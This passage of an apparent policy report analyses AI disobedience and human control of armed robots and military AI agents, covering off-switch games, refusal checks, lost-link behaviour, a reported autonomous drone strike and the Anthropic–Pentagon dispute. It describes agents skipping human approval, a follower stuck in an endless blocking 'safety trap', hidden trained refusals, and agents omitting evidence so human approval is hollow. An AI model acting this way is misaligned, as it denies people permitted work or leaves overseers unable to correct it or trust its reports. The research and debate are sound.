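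Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects on more practical grounds that the robot benefits from obeying a shutdown command only if its programmers have described human values correctly enough for the command to be informative. An error in that description can remove the benefit, yet people need an off switch for just this sort of error. Carey suggests looking for systems that obey shutdown commands on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module. For a field agent, that supports wiring the halt button directly to the weapon's lock, so that it works even if the rest of the robot is faulty.

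The game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The assistant knows whether the code is the old or new type, and the user knows whether her computer is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely.

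| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old computer | +3 | −5 |
| New computer | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user, who cannot see the code, does best to approve it only on a new computer, for an average value of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average value rises to 1.75. So the best policy sometimes skips asking even a perfectly rational human. Giving the human more information does not reliably prevent this, and in some cases it makes the best policy defer less. But if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, she can safely make every decision.

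A robot in a corridor rarely has time to describe everything it has observed. Still, the assistant in the example acts without asking only where the worst result is −1. This suggests that a field agent should be free to do the same when a mistake would do little harm, as with a spoken warning, but should have to ask before doing anything it cannot undo.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that machines will resist shutdown as readily as such models suggest, arguing that the claim needs substantial further assumptions and evidence. It also argues that the technical remedies reduce performance. Today's field agents are more likely to miss a stop command than to resist one, for example because the radio is jammed or the microphone does not pick up a shout.

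The most serious limitation for the use of force is that U measures value to the human who decides, so the interests of the man in the doorway count only if the leader cares about them. A leader who wants revenge for a dead colleague may know exactly what she wants, and the robot would then maximize U by deferring to her. A robot that should sometimes refuse therefore needs norms that do not come from the person giving the order.

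### Five checks before accepting an order

In 2015, the roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed that a robot should run five checks before it accepts a command. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) summarises these checks. The table applies them to two readings of the command "stop him".

| Check | "Warn him and block his way" | "Shoot him" |
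|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it? | Yes | Yes |
| Capacity: is it physically able to? | Yes, if the loudspeaker works and the corridor is narrow enough | Yes, if nobody else is in the line of fire |
| Priority and timing: can it do this now? | Yes, unless moving would expose the team | Yes, but a warning should normally come first |
| Social role: does the speaker's role oblige the robot to do it? | Yes, she leads the team | Only if her authority covers lethal force while the command post is out of contact |
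| Permissibility: would it break a norm? | No | Yes, because nobody knows what he is holding |

The warning passes every check, but the shot fails the last one. The checks therefore narrow the choice of readings, since the robot has no reason to ask whether the leader meant something it may not do anyway. They do not establish which reading she meant, because they start from a command whose meaning is already clear.

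The robot can also act while it checks what the leader meant. It can start on the harmless reading of the order at once and announce what it is doing ("warning him, holding fire"), so no time is lost waiting for an answer and the leader can correct it if she meant something else. This works only when one reading is both permissible and easy to reverse. It doesn't work for "Cut the red wire", because the robot can't easily undo the cut.

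The permissibility check is the most morally important check and the hardest to build, because it requires telling military targets from civilian ones and judging whether a person is surrendering or poses a threat, which machines do badly.

### What guide dogs do

Intelligent disobedience means refusing an order because following it would cause harm that the person giving it did not intend or is not allowed to order. The idea comes from guide dogs. If a blind handler tells a well-trained dog to go forward when a car is coming, the dog stays where it is. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) argues that AI teammates need the same ability.

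She describes five steps from earlier work with Peter Stone. The agent has standing goals, such as the handler's safety. It interprets the current instruction, infers the plan behind it, and checks whether that plan conflicts with the goals. If it does, the agent mediates by proposing an alternative, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the instruction.

This approach differs from checking one command at a time because the agent infers the plan. A guide robot might find that the next turn its handler wants is safe but leads to a crossing she cannot manage. It can then suggest another route at the turn instead of having to refuse at the kerb. A search robot could similarly warn a leader that her route will take the team past a doorway it cannot see into, well before anyone has to decide whether to shoot.

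Mirsky also grades disobedience by how much autonomy the agent has. At level 0 the agent has none, so it can only appear to disobey, for instance when a motor fails. The last column of the table is this report's addition for armed robots.

| Level | Mirsky's example of disobedience | Armed equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Support | A grammar checker corrects a critical error after the user has dismissed the suggestion | A gunsight repeats "no weapon visible" after the officer has dismissed the message |
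| 2. Occasional autonomy | A robot vacuum refuses to go on because a small animal is in its path | A robot declines to fire |
| 3. Limited autonomy | A surgical robot pauses a surgeon's suturing because it detects bleeding | A robot locks a weapon that a person is firing by remote control |
| 4. Full autonomy under constraints | A warehouse robot crosses a restricted zone in an emergency | A robot leaves the area its orders confine it to |
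| 5. Full autonomy | A farm-management system switches to a crop outside its mission | A robot replaces its mission with another |

A guide dog that refuses to move is at level 2, and one that pulls its handler around an obstacle is briefly at level 3. Mirsky finds few examples of level 4 or above in current systems.

The scale grades how much initiative the disobedience takes, but not whether it leads to more or less force. For weapons, the effect on force matters most. Disobedience that reduces force can be acceptable up to level 3, although locking a weapon in an officer's hands as she defends herself could get her killed. A robot that oversteps its limits to use force would be intolerable at any level, however good its reasons. Mirsky recommends starting with fully cooperative settings, such as guide robots, before moving to more complex ones like law enforcement.

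Guide dogs also have a much simpler task. The handler doesn't want to walk into a car, so the dog serves the handler's goal by refusing. If a leader orders a shot, refusing may protect a stranger but go against what the leader wants, and the leader may be right to want it.

In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model the guide-dog situation as a mathematical game and keep this feature. A leader proposes actions, and a follower obeys or disobeys. The leader can recognise an action that reaches her goal, but cannot tell harmful actions from merely unhelpful ones. The follower can tell all three apart. It gains a point for blocking an action that would harm the leader and loses a point for blocking any other. If a safe path to the goal exists, the leader and follower reach the goal safely when both play optimally, even though the follower gets no reward for reaching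 it.

If no safe path exists, the pair can end up in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap. The leader keeps proposing actions and the follower keeps blocking the harmful ones, so nobody is hurt but the pair makes no progress. The follower gains a point for every block, so it keeps earning reward while the pair is stuck. A designer who rewarded a search robot for each danger it averted could produce a robot that holds the team on a staircase indefinitely because every way forward carries some risk. Waiting is always safe in the game because nothing in the world changes, but in a real building wounded people continue to bleed while the team waits.

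### Reasons and overrides

Related research studies rebel agents. Alexandra Coman and Héctor Muñoz-Avila introduced the term in 2014, in work on believable characters, for agents that may refuse a goal or plan that conflicts with their own motivation. This suits a fictional character, but an army would not want a weapon to behave this way. Slavkovik and colleagues prefer the narrower term "non-compliance" for refusing an explicit command, whatever the grounds. They argue that a machine should refuse a command only if it can justify the refusal, and that people should often be able to override it.

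Slavkovik and colleagues sort refusals by whether the user may overrule them. She may insist on a command that endangers only herself, or one that the machine objects to as unethical, antisocial or illegal. If the command would damage the machine or waste effort, she may insist only in an emergency. She may never insist on a command that endangers other people nearby, because they have not consented to the risk. The scheme isn't entirely consistent, since the paper also says a handler should have no power to order a robot guide dog into traffic, where the danger is mainly to her. Anyone who overrides a refusal shows that she has the authority to do so and accepts liability for the result.

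The scheme works well in their examples, which are mostly domestic, such as a passenger who makes a robot taxi do an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital. With a weapon, the outcome depends on how the robot describes its objection. The leader may insist on shooting the man if the robot objects that the shot would be illegal, but not if it objects that the shot would endanger someone other than her. Both descriptions are correct, so an armed robot should treat every unlawful shot at a person as a danger to someone who has not consented. A commander's willingness to accept liability is a good reason to let her damage a robot, but it does not make killing a prisoner any more permissible.

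### The soldier's duty to refuse

Soldiers have long faced a version of this problem. The law of armed conflict requires them to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a soldier accused of a war crime can plead superior orders only if he was legally obliged to obey the order, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful.

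The word "manifestly" reflects a compromise. An army cannot function if soldiers debate every order, and a private often lacks information that would explain an odd one. The law therefore requires soldiers to refuse an order when the wrong would be obvious to anyone, and mostly lets them presume that other orders are lawful.

One argument for giving machines some capacity to refuse orders is that people who order atrocities have always needed others to carry them out, and those others have sometimes refused. Perfectly obedient robots would remove that check. A robot also risks nothing by refusing, whereas a soldier may face a court-martial or worse.

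But this threshold needs adjusting for machines. A machine may miss what is obvious to a soldier. For example, it could misclassify a kneeling prisoner as a crouching rifleman and shoot him. Its list of refusals therefore has to consist of things it can detect. A robot working beside an armed team can also have a lower threshold for refusing than a soldier. If it wrongly declines to fire, the team still has its own weapons, so the mistake usually does the team less harm than a wrong shot would do the victim. This no longer holds if the robot is the team's only protection.

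### The case against machines that refuse

Most of a robot's refusals may be wrong even if it is good at spotting unlawful orders, because such orders are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 1,000 orders to fire are unlawful, and that the robot refuses 90% of those and 5% of the lawful ones. It will refuse 4.5 unlawful orders and about 50 lawful ones (0.05 × 995 = 49.75), so about eleven in twelve refusals will be mistaken. The same base-rate effect occurs with threat detectors. After a dozen false refusals, a team would probably look for a way to disable the refusal function.

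Enemies can also exploit refusals. If a robot will not fire at a vehicle with a red cross, someone will paint red crosses on ammunition trucks, even though misusing the emblem is unlawful. Mirsky warns of a similar problem inside the system, where an attacker may use a machine's mechanism for disregarding instructions to make it disregard its safeguards. She suggests a second layer of protection around the mechanism.

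Officers' main objection to letting an agent refuse orders is loss of command. A commander who sends a robot to cover a street has to know that it will do so. If it might refuse on grounds she cannot predict, she has to plan as though it were absent. Whoever wrote the grounds for refusal also gains some control over her operation, which is why suppliers' built-in refusals have already led to a court fight over control.

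These objections are strongest against a robot that reasons freely about ethics and acts on its conclusions, and much weaker against a short list of refusals that the army has approved, that the team has trained with, and that only ever reduce force. Slavkovik and colleagues call a machine with such a fixed list "deliberately non-compliant" and consider the approach simple but not very robust, since the list will miss cases. That criticism is fair, but in the cases the list misses, the robot is no worse than a weapon that never refuses.

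### When nobody answers

Lost-link behaviour is what the agent does when it cannot reach its human supervisors. Somebody chooses this behaviour before the mission starts. The choice is moral as well as technical, because it determines what happens to people whom nobody will be able to consult, but engineers often treat it as a technical setting. There are four main options.

- **Holding.** The robot stays where it is with its weapon locked. It will not shoot anyone, but it may block an exit or fall into the wrong hands.
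- **Withdrawing.** It returns along its route. This saves the machine, and may take away the cover that someone was sheltering behind.
- **Continuing.** It carries on with the non-violent part of its task, such as mapping rooms or carrying a casualty out. If conditions have changed, it may be carrying on with the wrong thing.
- **Engaging.** It selects targets and fires at them without supervision.

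In the off-switch example, a robot that loses its link can no longer ask, so it compares acting, at −2, with holding, at 0, and holds. But a robot that put the probability of danger at 0.9 would value acting at 7 and shoot, so the game alone cannot rule out engagement. The asymmetric rule does, because a person's power to halt force is useless if the order cannot reach the weapon. A lost link should reduce what a robot may do and never add to it. Otherwise, the robot could gain powers its commanders had withheld whenever an enemy jammed the link or a thick concrete wall blocked it.

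The military objection is that jamming is routine, so an enemy can disable any weapon that stops attacking when it loses its link. This is a real disadvantage, but commanders can reduce it by letting a weapon finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen, as with an interceptor in its last seconds of flight. In that case a person has judged the target, even though nobody can now revise that judgement. Choosing a new target after the link is lost is different, because no person has judged that target and nobody can meet the duty to call off a mistaken attack.

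### The ten drones near Chasiv Yar

The best-known report of weapons engaging targets without a link to an operator appeared in New Scientist on 10 June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, described a test in which ten quadcopters searched for targets on their own and killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024.

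According to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* ("Terminators at the Front"), the drones flew three to five kilometres to the front in about ten minutes, then entered a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for targets and attacked them. A Ukrainian unit later sent piloted drones to see what had happened. Kokhanovskyy described the targets as a couple of soldiers and a truck.

The drones had no communications link by design, and people chose engagement before launch for everything the drones might find in the area. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all". Several accounts, including Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, say the drones were cut off from their link, which makes it sound as if something failed in flight and the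 drones carried on.

The evidence is thin and comes from one man, who supplied the technology, has an interest in its reputation and did not oversee the test. No recording of the attacks exists. The claim that these drones killed the soldiers is an inference from what the piloted drones found afterwards, and many other things on the battlefield could have killed them. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the account. Nevertheless, Tyson (2026), in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, and other news reports presented it in their headlines as the first time autonomous weapons had killed people. It is better treated as a plausible claim that nobody has independently verified. The components existed in 2024 and, according to Small Wars Journal, drones operating without a constant human link have become fairly common in Ukraine, so the new element would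 be the drones' authority to choose targets and kill them.

Official policy also suggests that the test was not normal practice. The Ukrainian news site Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that the defence ministry bars full autonomy in the final stage of a strike, and that Kokhanovskyy gave this as the reason the technology was not in wide use. An officer from a drone regiment not involved in the test told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in the loop. But Kokhanovskyy also said that the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax the ministry's rule.

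If the account is accurate, the test shows what the engagement option means in practice. Kokhanovskyy said that everything the drones saw would be killed. A wounded man or a medic in that area could not have got the drones to spare him, and the people who sent them could not have spared him even if they had wanted to.

### The leader is still in the corridor

In the building, the robot has lost its link to the command post, but this gives it no new authority. The team leader is within earshot and all four members can halt it, so it should not act as if it were alone. It should warn the man, block his way if it can do so without exposing the team, and announce that it is holding fire. If the leader then shouts "shoot him" and presses the switch while the object is still unidentified, the robot should refuse and tell her why. She may have a better view and be right, but she is armed and standing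 beside the robot, so she can fire if she sees a gun. If the robot has gone ahead and the team can no longer see the man, someone could die because it refuses to fire. The team should know this before they send it ahead.

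## How much human control is enough, and who sets the limits

The team in the building can halt the robot, and it can't fire until one of them presses a switch. That gives them physical control over its weapon, but this control means little if the person at the switch knows only what the robot's screen shows her. Campaigners and many governments therefore call for meaningful human control, which requires that humans keep enough influence over a use of force, and understand it well enough, to be responsible for it.

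### Tracking and tracing

In a 2018 article on autonomous systems, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed the best-known definition, which has two conditions.

- **Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on.
- **Tracing** means that the system's acts trace back to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

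An inspector could check the tracking condition by changing a fact that would matter to a conscientious person. For example, she could test whether the weapon holds fire when a man in a doorway puts his hands up. To check the tracing condition, she would look for someone who could have foreseen, at least in outline, what the machine would do, and who knew they would have to answer for it. That person might be a designer or a commander instead of the operator. Neither condition requires a human to approve each shot, so an autonomous weapon could in principle satisfy both.

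A system can also satisfy one condition and fail the other, as some invented cases show.

| System | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| A mine, laid by an army engineer who knows exactly what it does and accepts responsibility for it | No, because it explodes under a child as readily as under a soldier | Yes |
| A sentry robot whose trained model holds fire whenever a careful officer would. Its supplier never expected it to guard a checkpoint, and the unit had one day's training | Yes | No, because nobody understands both the machine and its task |
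| A button with which an operator confirms a stream of software alerts | Often no | Often no |
| A robot that a trained officer drives and fires, using a clear camera feed | Yes, through the officer | Yes |

The confirm button looks like the safest arrangement after the last one, since a human approves every shot. But suppose the software sends the operator 60 requests an hour, and checking one properly takes five minutes. She can check 12 and has to decide the other 48 on the software's word. If she approves whatever it labels hostile, her approval changes only when the label changes. The weapon will then shoot a man who has dropped his rifle if the label stays the same, so tracking fails. Tracing fails too if nobody has told her how often the label is wrong, because she cannot foresee what her approvals will lead to. The same button could satisfy both conditions if she received three requests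 an hour, saw the camera image and knew the error rate. (People also over-rely on machines when they have time to check, which is a problem of trust.)

The definition depends heavily on the word "relevant". A weapon that responded perfectly to a commander who wanted revenge would track somebody's reasons, but not the relevant ones. Law and ethics must determine which reasons count, and for a police robot these include the suspect's interest in staying alive. Both conditions can also be met to different degrees, and the definition does not specify how much of each is enough.

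### When software prepares the decision

Control is harder to keep when software has shaped a decision before it reaches a person. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that some AI agents leave the later human decision with almost no content. (The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.)

Davidovic is concerned with agents built on language models. Such an agent takes a goal in ordinary words, plans the steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, and repeats the process until it determines that the goal is met. For example, a commander might say that a hostage is probably on one of several trucks and ask which one. The agent could compare all the available sensor data and find that three cameras had picked up a little blue that matched the hostage's clothing. She thinks the four features that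 make these agents useful also displace human judgement.

- **Initiative.** The agent decides which drone or sensor to send, when it has enough evidence and when to consult a person.
- **Interpretation.** It decides what conflicting reports mean, such as a drone video of four vehicles and a patrol's report of a small convoy.
- **Goal-directedness.** It splits an order into smaller goals and reorders them as events unfold, so it partly redefines what the commander wanted.
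- **Memory.** It may accept weaker evidence about a vehicle because it remembers that tree shade altered the colour of a similar one. Two situations that look the same to an observer can then get different treatment.

Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Human judgement counts as control only if it is a key part of the explanation of why this target was hit and not another.
2. The main part of that explanation is usually which evidence somebody collected, how they combined it and what they passed on.
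3. When an agent does this work, it makes those choices itself.
4. The person who approves the strike therefore contributes too little to the explanation, even if she is free to say no.

Davidovic rules out using such agents to combine intelligence or manage battles when lives are at stake. She does not rule out all agents or all military AI. For instance, she accepts that human judgement can reduce the risks of image-recognition software that identifies targets for one-way attack drones.

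It is unclear how far armies already use the agents Davidovic excludes. She finds no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management product from the defence company Anduril, has a language-model agent at its core. But according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished, the US defence department announced in June 2026 that it was building a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. Its chief AI officer said that this would keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". If Davidovic is right, that will be very hard to do.

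### Does the argument work?

Davidovic uses the example of a prosecutor to answer the likely objection that a person still approves the strike. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling a suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives him an alibi. If she charges him, the officer's omission mostly explains why, even though she signed the papers.

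She considers two other places where human judgement might enter. Developers exercise it when they build and test the agent, but she thinks the agent's goals and memory shift in ways that take the outcome too far from what they intended. People could supervise the agent as it works, but she doubts they could keep up without a second AI tool, which would itself do some interpreting.

The prosecutor example is most convincing about omissions. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 items and passes 20 to a commander. Her staff can compare those 20 with the originals in an afternoon and may find mistakes, but they have no time to read the other 9,980, which may include the message showing that a building is now a school. A partial remedy is to use different data for a separate search for reasons not to attack. One suggestion in the Bloomberg report is an automatic check against public maps that flags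 anomalies for a person to review. That would help with schools on the map, but not with a family that moved into a warehouse last week.

The example is less convincing as proof that something entirely new has happened. Human analysts have always decided which intelligence reaches a general, and Davidovic's police officer is a human filter too. But nobody can discipline an agent that acts as the filter, or question it as a court would question the officer, so the main loss is in tracing. The commander also still has something to decide, because even with a perfect account of the target she must judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and her refusal would prevent the strike.

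Some of the problem also depends on design. Davidovic points out that a language model may end up interpreting even a written rule about when to consult a person. A separate rule checker prevents this by applying the rule itself, for instance by requiring human review whenever the agent nominates a person as a target. She similarly recommends guardrails that no language model interprets. These would limit the agent's initiative, but not its choice of what to leave out.

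The argument therefore shows that final approval is not proof of human control. It gives weaker support to the claim that such agents should never be used in targeting. Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic anyway, and advises governments to stop relying on human judgement where it has no effect and to put more work into testing and oversight. The advice is sensible, but a government that simply wanted fewer human approvals could also cite it.

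In the corridor, the leader has more control than an operator with a confirm button, because she can see the man herself. If he raises his hands, she can halt the robot even if its software misses the gesture. For her control to be meaningful, she also has to know how often the threat label is wrong in a building like this one, and what the robot will do when she uses her switch or shouts an order. Software outside the robot could also weaken her control. If an agent summarised the emergency calls before the search and left out one from a resident hiding on that floor, she would enter the corridor expecting only a gunman.

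### What official standards ask for

Governments mostly agree that humans should keep some control over weapons, but they want it for different reasons. Davidovic lists safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions. A government that mainly wants safety might be satisfied with good testing, while one that cares about dignity will probably want a person to choose each target.

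The US standard is in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. It requires reviews to ensure that a weapon's design allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" could mean that a soldier approves each shot, or that a commander decides where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

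The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to Bloomberg, which reviewed the document, a new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare and advances by adversaries may require completely autonomous systems. Elsewhere, the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

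The doctrine does not replace the directive, but the directive may also change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That deadline passed in September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued an update. It has continued to reorganise around such weapons, and on 30 September Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want the command to begin operating by October 2027.

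British officials are considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. One official argued that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". This is a reason to want faster weapons, but it is not in itself evidence that they would hit the right people. The International Committee of the Red Cross, by contrast, has urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, A News reports.

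| Standard | Human role | May a weapon pick out and attack a person unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels" of judgement | Possibly, after review |
| US targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Monitoring of actions that AI initiates, in future systems | Future wars may require it |
| Britain | Humans choose targets, though officials are reconsidering this | Not under the existing requirement |
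| Draft international text, December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgment and control" | Unclear, since it depends on the context |
| Red Cross proposal | A ban on weapons that directly target people, and limits on others | No |

All five are about war. None of them would determine what a police department may do with an armed robot.

States tried to agree on a common approach in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the treaty on conventional weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The conference instead chose a two-year process in which experts will recommend whether the resulting instrument should be binding. Supporters of a treaty argue that the technology is moving faster than diplomacy, that such weapons can behave unpredictably,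 and that regulation will be harder once they are common. In a United Nations resolution the month before the conference, 163 states had called for negotiations, according to the Red Cross. The United States, Russia and other leading developers want fewer restrictions, according to an Associated Press article on WFTV's site. The military reasons given in US doctrine are that combat may become too fast for human approval and that an opponent may not wait for it. Members of the conventional weapons treaty decide by consensus, so any one country could block a stronger text.

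### The dispute over Claude

A company that supplies an AI model for military use may add its own limits to those set by governments. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude language model since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the terms of that use among the undisputed facts. Military users could apply Claude to foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, among other things, but Anthropic did not allow them to use it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

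In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a contract term that allowed "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. The company also believed that AI had made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei presented the limits as engineering advice about the model and said he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. But Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply held values, so its objection was partly moral.

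The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a product within the law. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Justice Department told a court the restrictions could leave the military uncertain about how it could use Claude and could disable systems during operations. The two sides also disagreed about an overseas operation, which press reports identify as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use there, and that officials then questioned whether they could depend on the model. Amodei has said that Anthropic never objected to particular military operations.

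At a meeting in February, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to accept his terms. When it refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. In March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. No US company had publicly received that label under these laws before. Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

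### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found little support for the alleged security risk. The government had relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, then backed away from it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, but she objected to measures that went further, such as an order barring defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military work.

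On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law in this case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the reason. He did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions". He worried that a "critical defense system" that depended on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break without reviewing Claude's uses system by system, because such a review would have been slow and uncertain.

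Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" follows words about sabotage and malice and so should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor that openly insists on lawful restrictions must give in to the secretary or risk being labeled a national security threat.

The rulings differ partly because the laws are worded differently. The California case depended on a law about sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", which implies hostile intent. But the courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin concluded that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech, while the appeals court's majority concluded that they had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term.

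The rulings also treat Anthropic's limits differently. On the facts before Lin, the two prohibitions for military users existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude. The appeals court's majority worried that the company was willing and able to enforce its contract terms through training. Claude had refused some requests from government users. In the example the government cited most in California, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

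If a commander breaks a contract term, the supplier can complain or sue, but the machine keeps working. A trained refusal can stop the machine in the middle of a mission, and may do so in cases the supplier never intended, since training does not produce exact boundaries. A commander could plan around a refusal she had seen in exercises, but not around one that depended on how somebody worded a request.

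Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches almost every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

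The terms that other laboratories accepted are less clear. Hegseth's remark about other suppliers and his January order suggest that the laboratories agreed to allow any lawful use of their models. Neither shows whether their contracts contain further conditions, or whether their models will refuse some military requests in practice.

### Maker, state or commander

The company that makes a model has a strong claim to set limits because it has tested the model far more than any army has and knows best how the model fails. A buyer who wants a weapon quickly also has reasons to discount the company's warnings. US law may also protect a maker from having to build something it rejects. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) argues that Anthropic would have had to create new versions of Claude to satisfy the Pentagon. It relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis*, a 2023 case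 in which the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not force a web designer to make wedding sites for same-sex couples. *Anthropic v. Department of War* (Berry, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a brief from the libertarian Cato Institute, similarly treats the design of a model as protected expression. These arguments support a right to decline the work, but give much less support to a right to control a model after selling it.

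The main argument against letting a model's maker set the limits is that nobody elected it. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who are accountable to the president and the public. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object if a supplier with other politics sold a model that refused to help defend a particular ally. Hidden limits would be worse still. The government later argued in court, as Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* describes, that Anthropic might secretly build in restrictions that the Pentagon's tests would miss. Anthropic replied that the government had invented this justification after its first one failed. Whatever the truth about Anthropic, any army that buys a model it cannot fully inspect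 has some reason to worry about hidden restrictions.

The state can answer the objection about accountability. It declares the war or employs the police, and courts and legislatures can restrain it. It can also impose the same limits on every supplier, so that safety does not depend on which company won the contract. But the state would be restricting itself. A promise to use a model only lawfully protects people no better than the law does, and there is little law on autonomous weapons. The main constraint on the Pentagon is a standard of "appropriate" judgement, which it wrote and can rewrite, and it revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public. Surveillance raises the same problem if, as Anthropic argued, existing law has not kept up with AI.

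A commander in the field knows things that neither the company nor the ministry could have known. A rule against firing near a hospital may be wrong when gunmen are shooting patients inside. The US doctrine also holds commanders responsible for the effects of force in their area, and it seems unfair to hold someone responsible for a machine whose limits other people chose. But the commander has the least time to think and probably knows the least about how the model fails. She may also be frightened, or angry about a dead colleague. If she can lift a limit whenever she thinks it necessary, she will tend to lift it when someone most needs its protection.

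The state, the maker and the commander could have different powers over the limits. The state could set the outer limits in public law. The maker could add its own, provided that it discloses every refusal it knows it has trained into the model and gives the army time to test for others. The commander could tighten the limits for a mission but not loosen them, just as any member of the team may halt the robot but only some may order it to use force. An undisclosed limit would then count as a defect, even if it only reduced the robot's use of force, because people may be relying on the robot to protect them.

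This arrangement works badly if the state's limits are too loose. The maker can refuse to sell, but that is a weak check when other suppliers are willing, as Hegseth pointed out. It is weaker still if a company that refuses can lose its business with every defence contractor. But a government that thinks a disclosed limit is dangerous must be free to buy something else, and may also have good reason to keep the model out of its contractors' weapons. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers, but it is still unresolved how much further a government may go against a company that has openly refused.

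## Trust: relying on the agent neither too much nor too little

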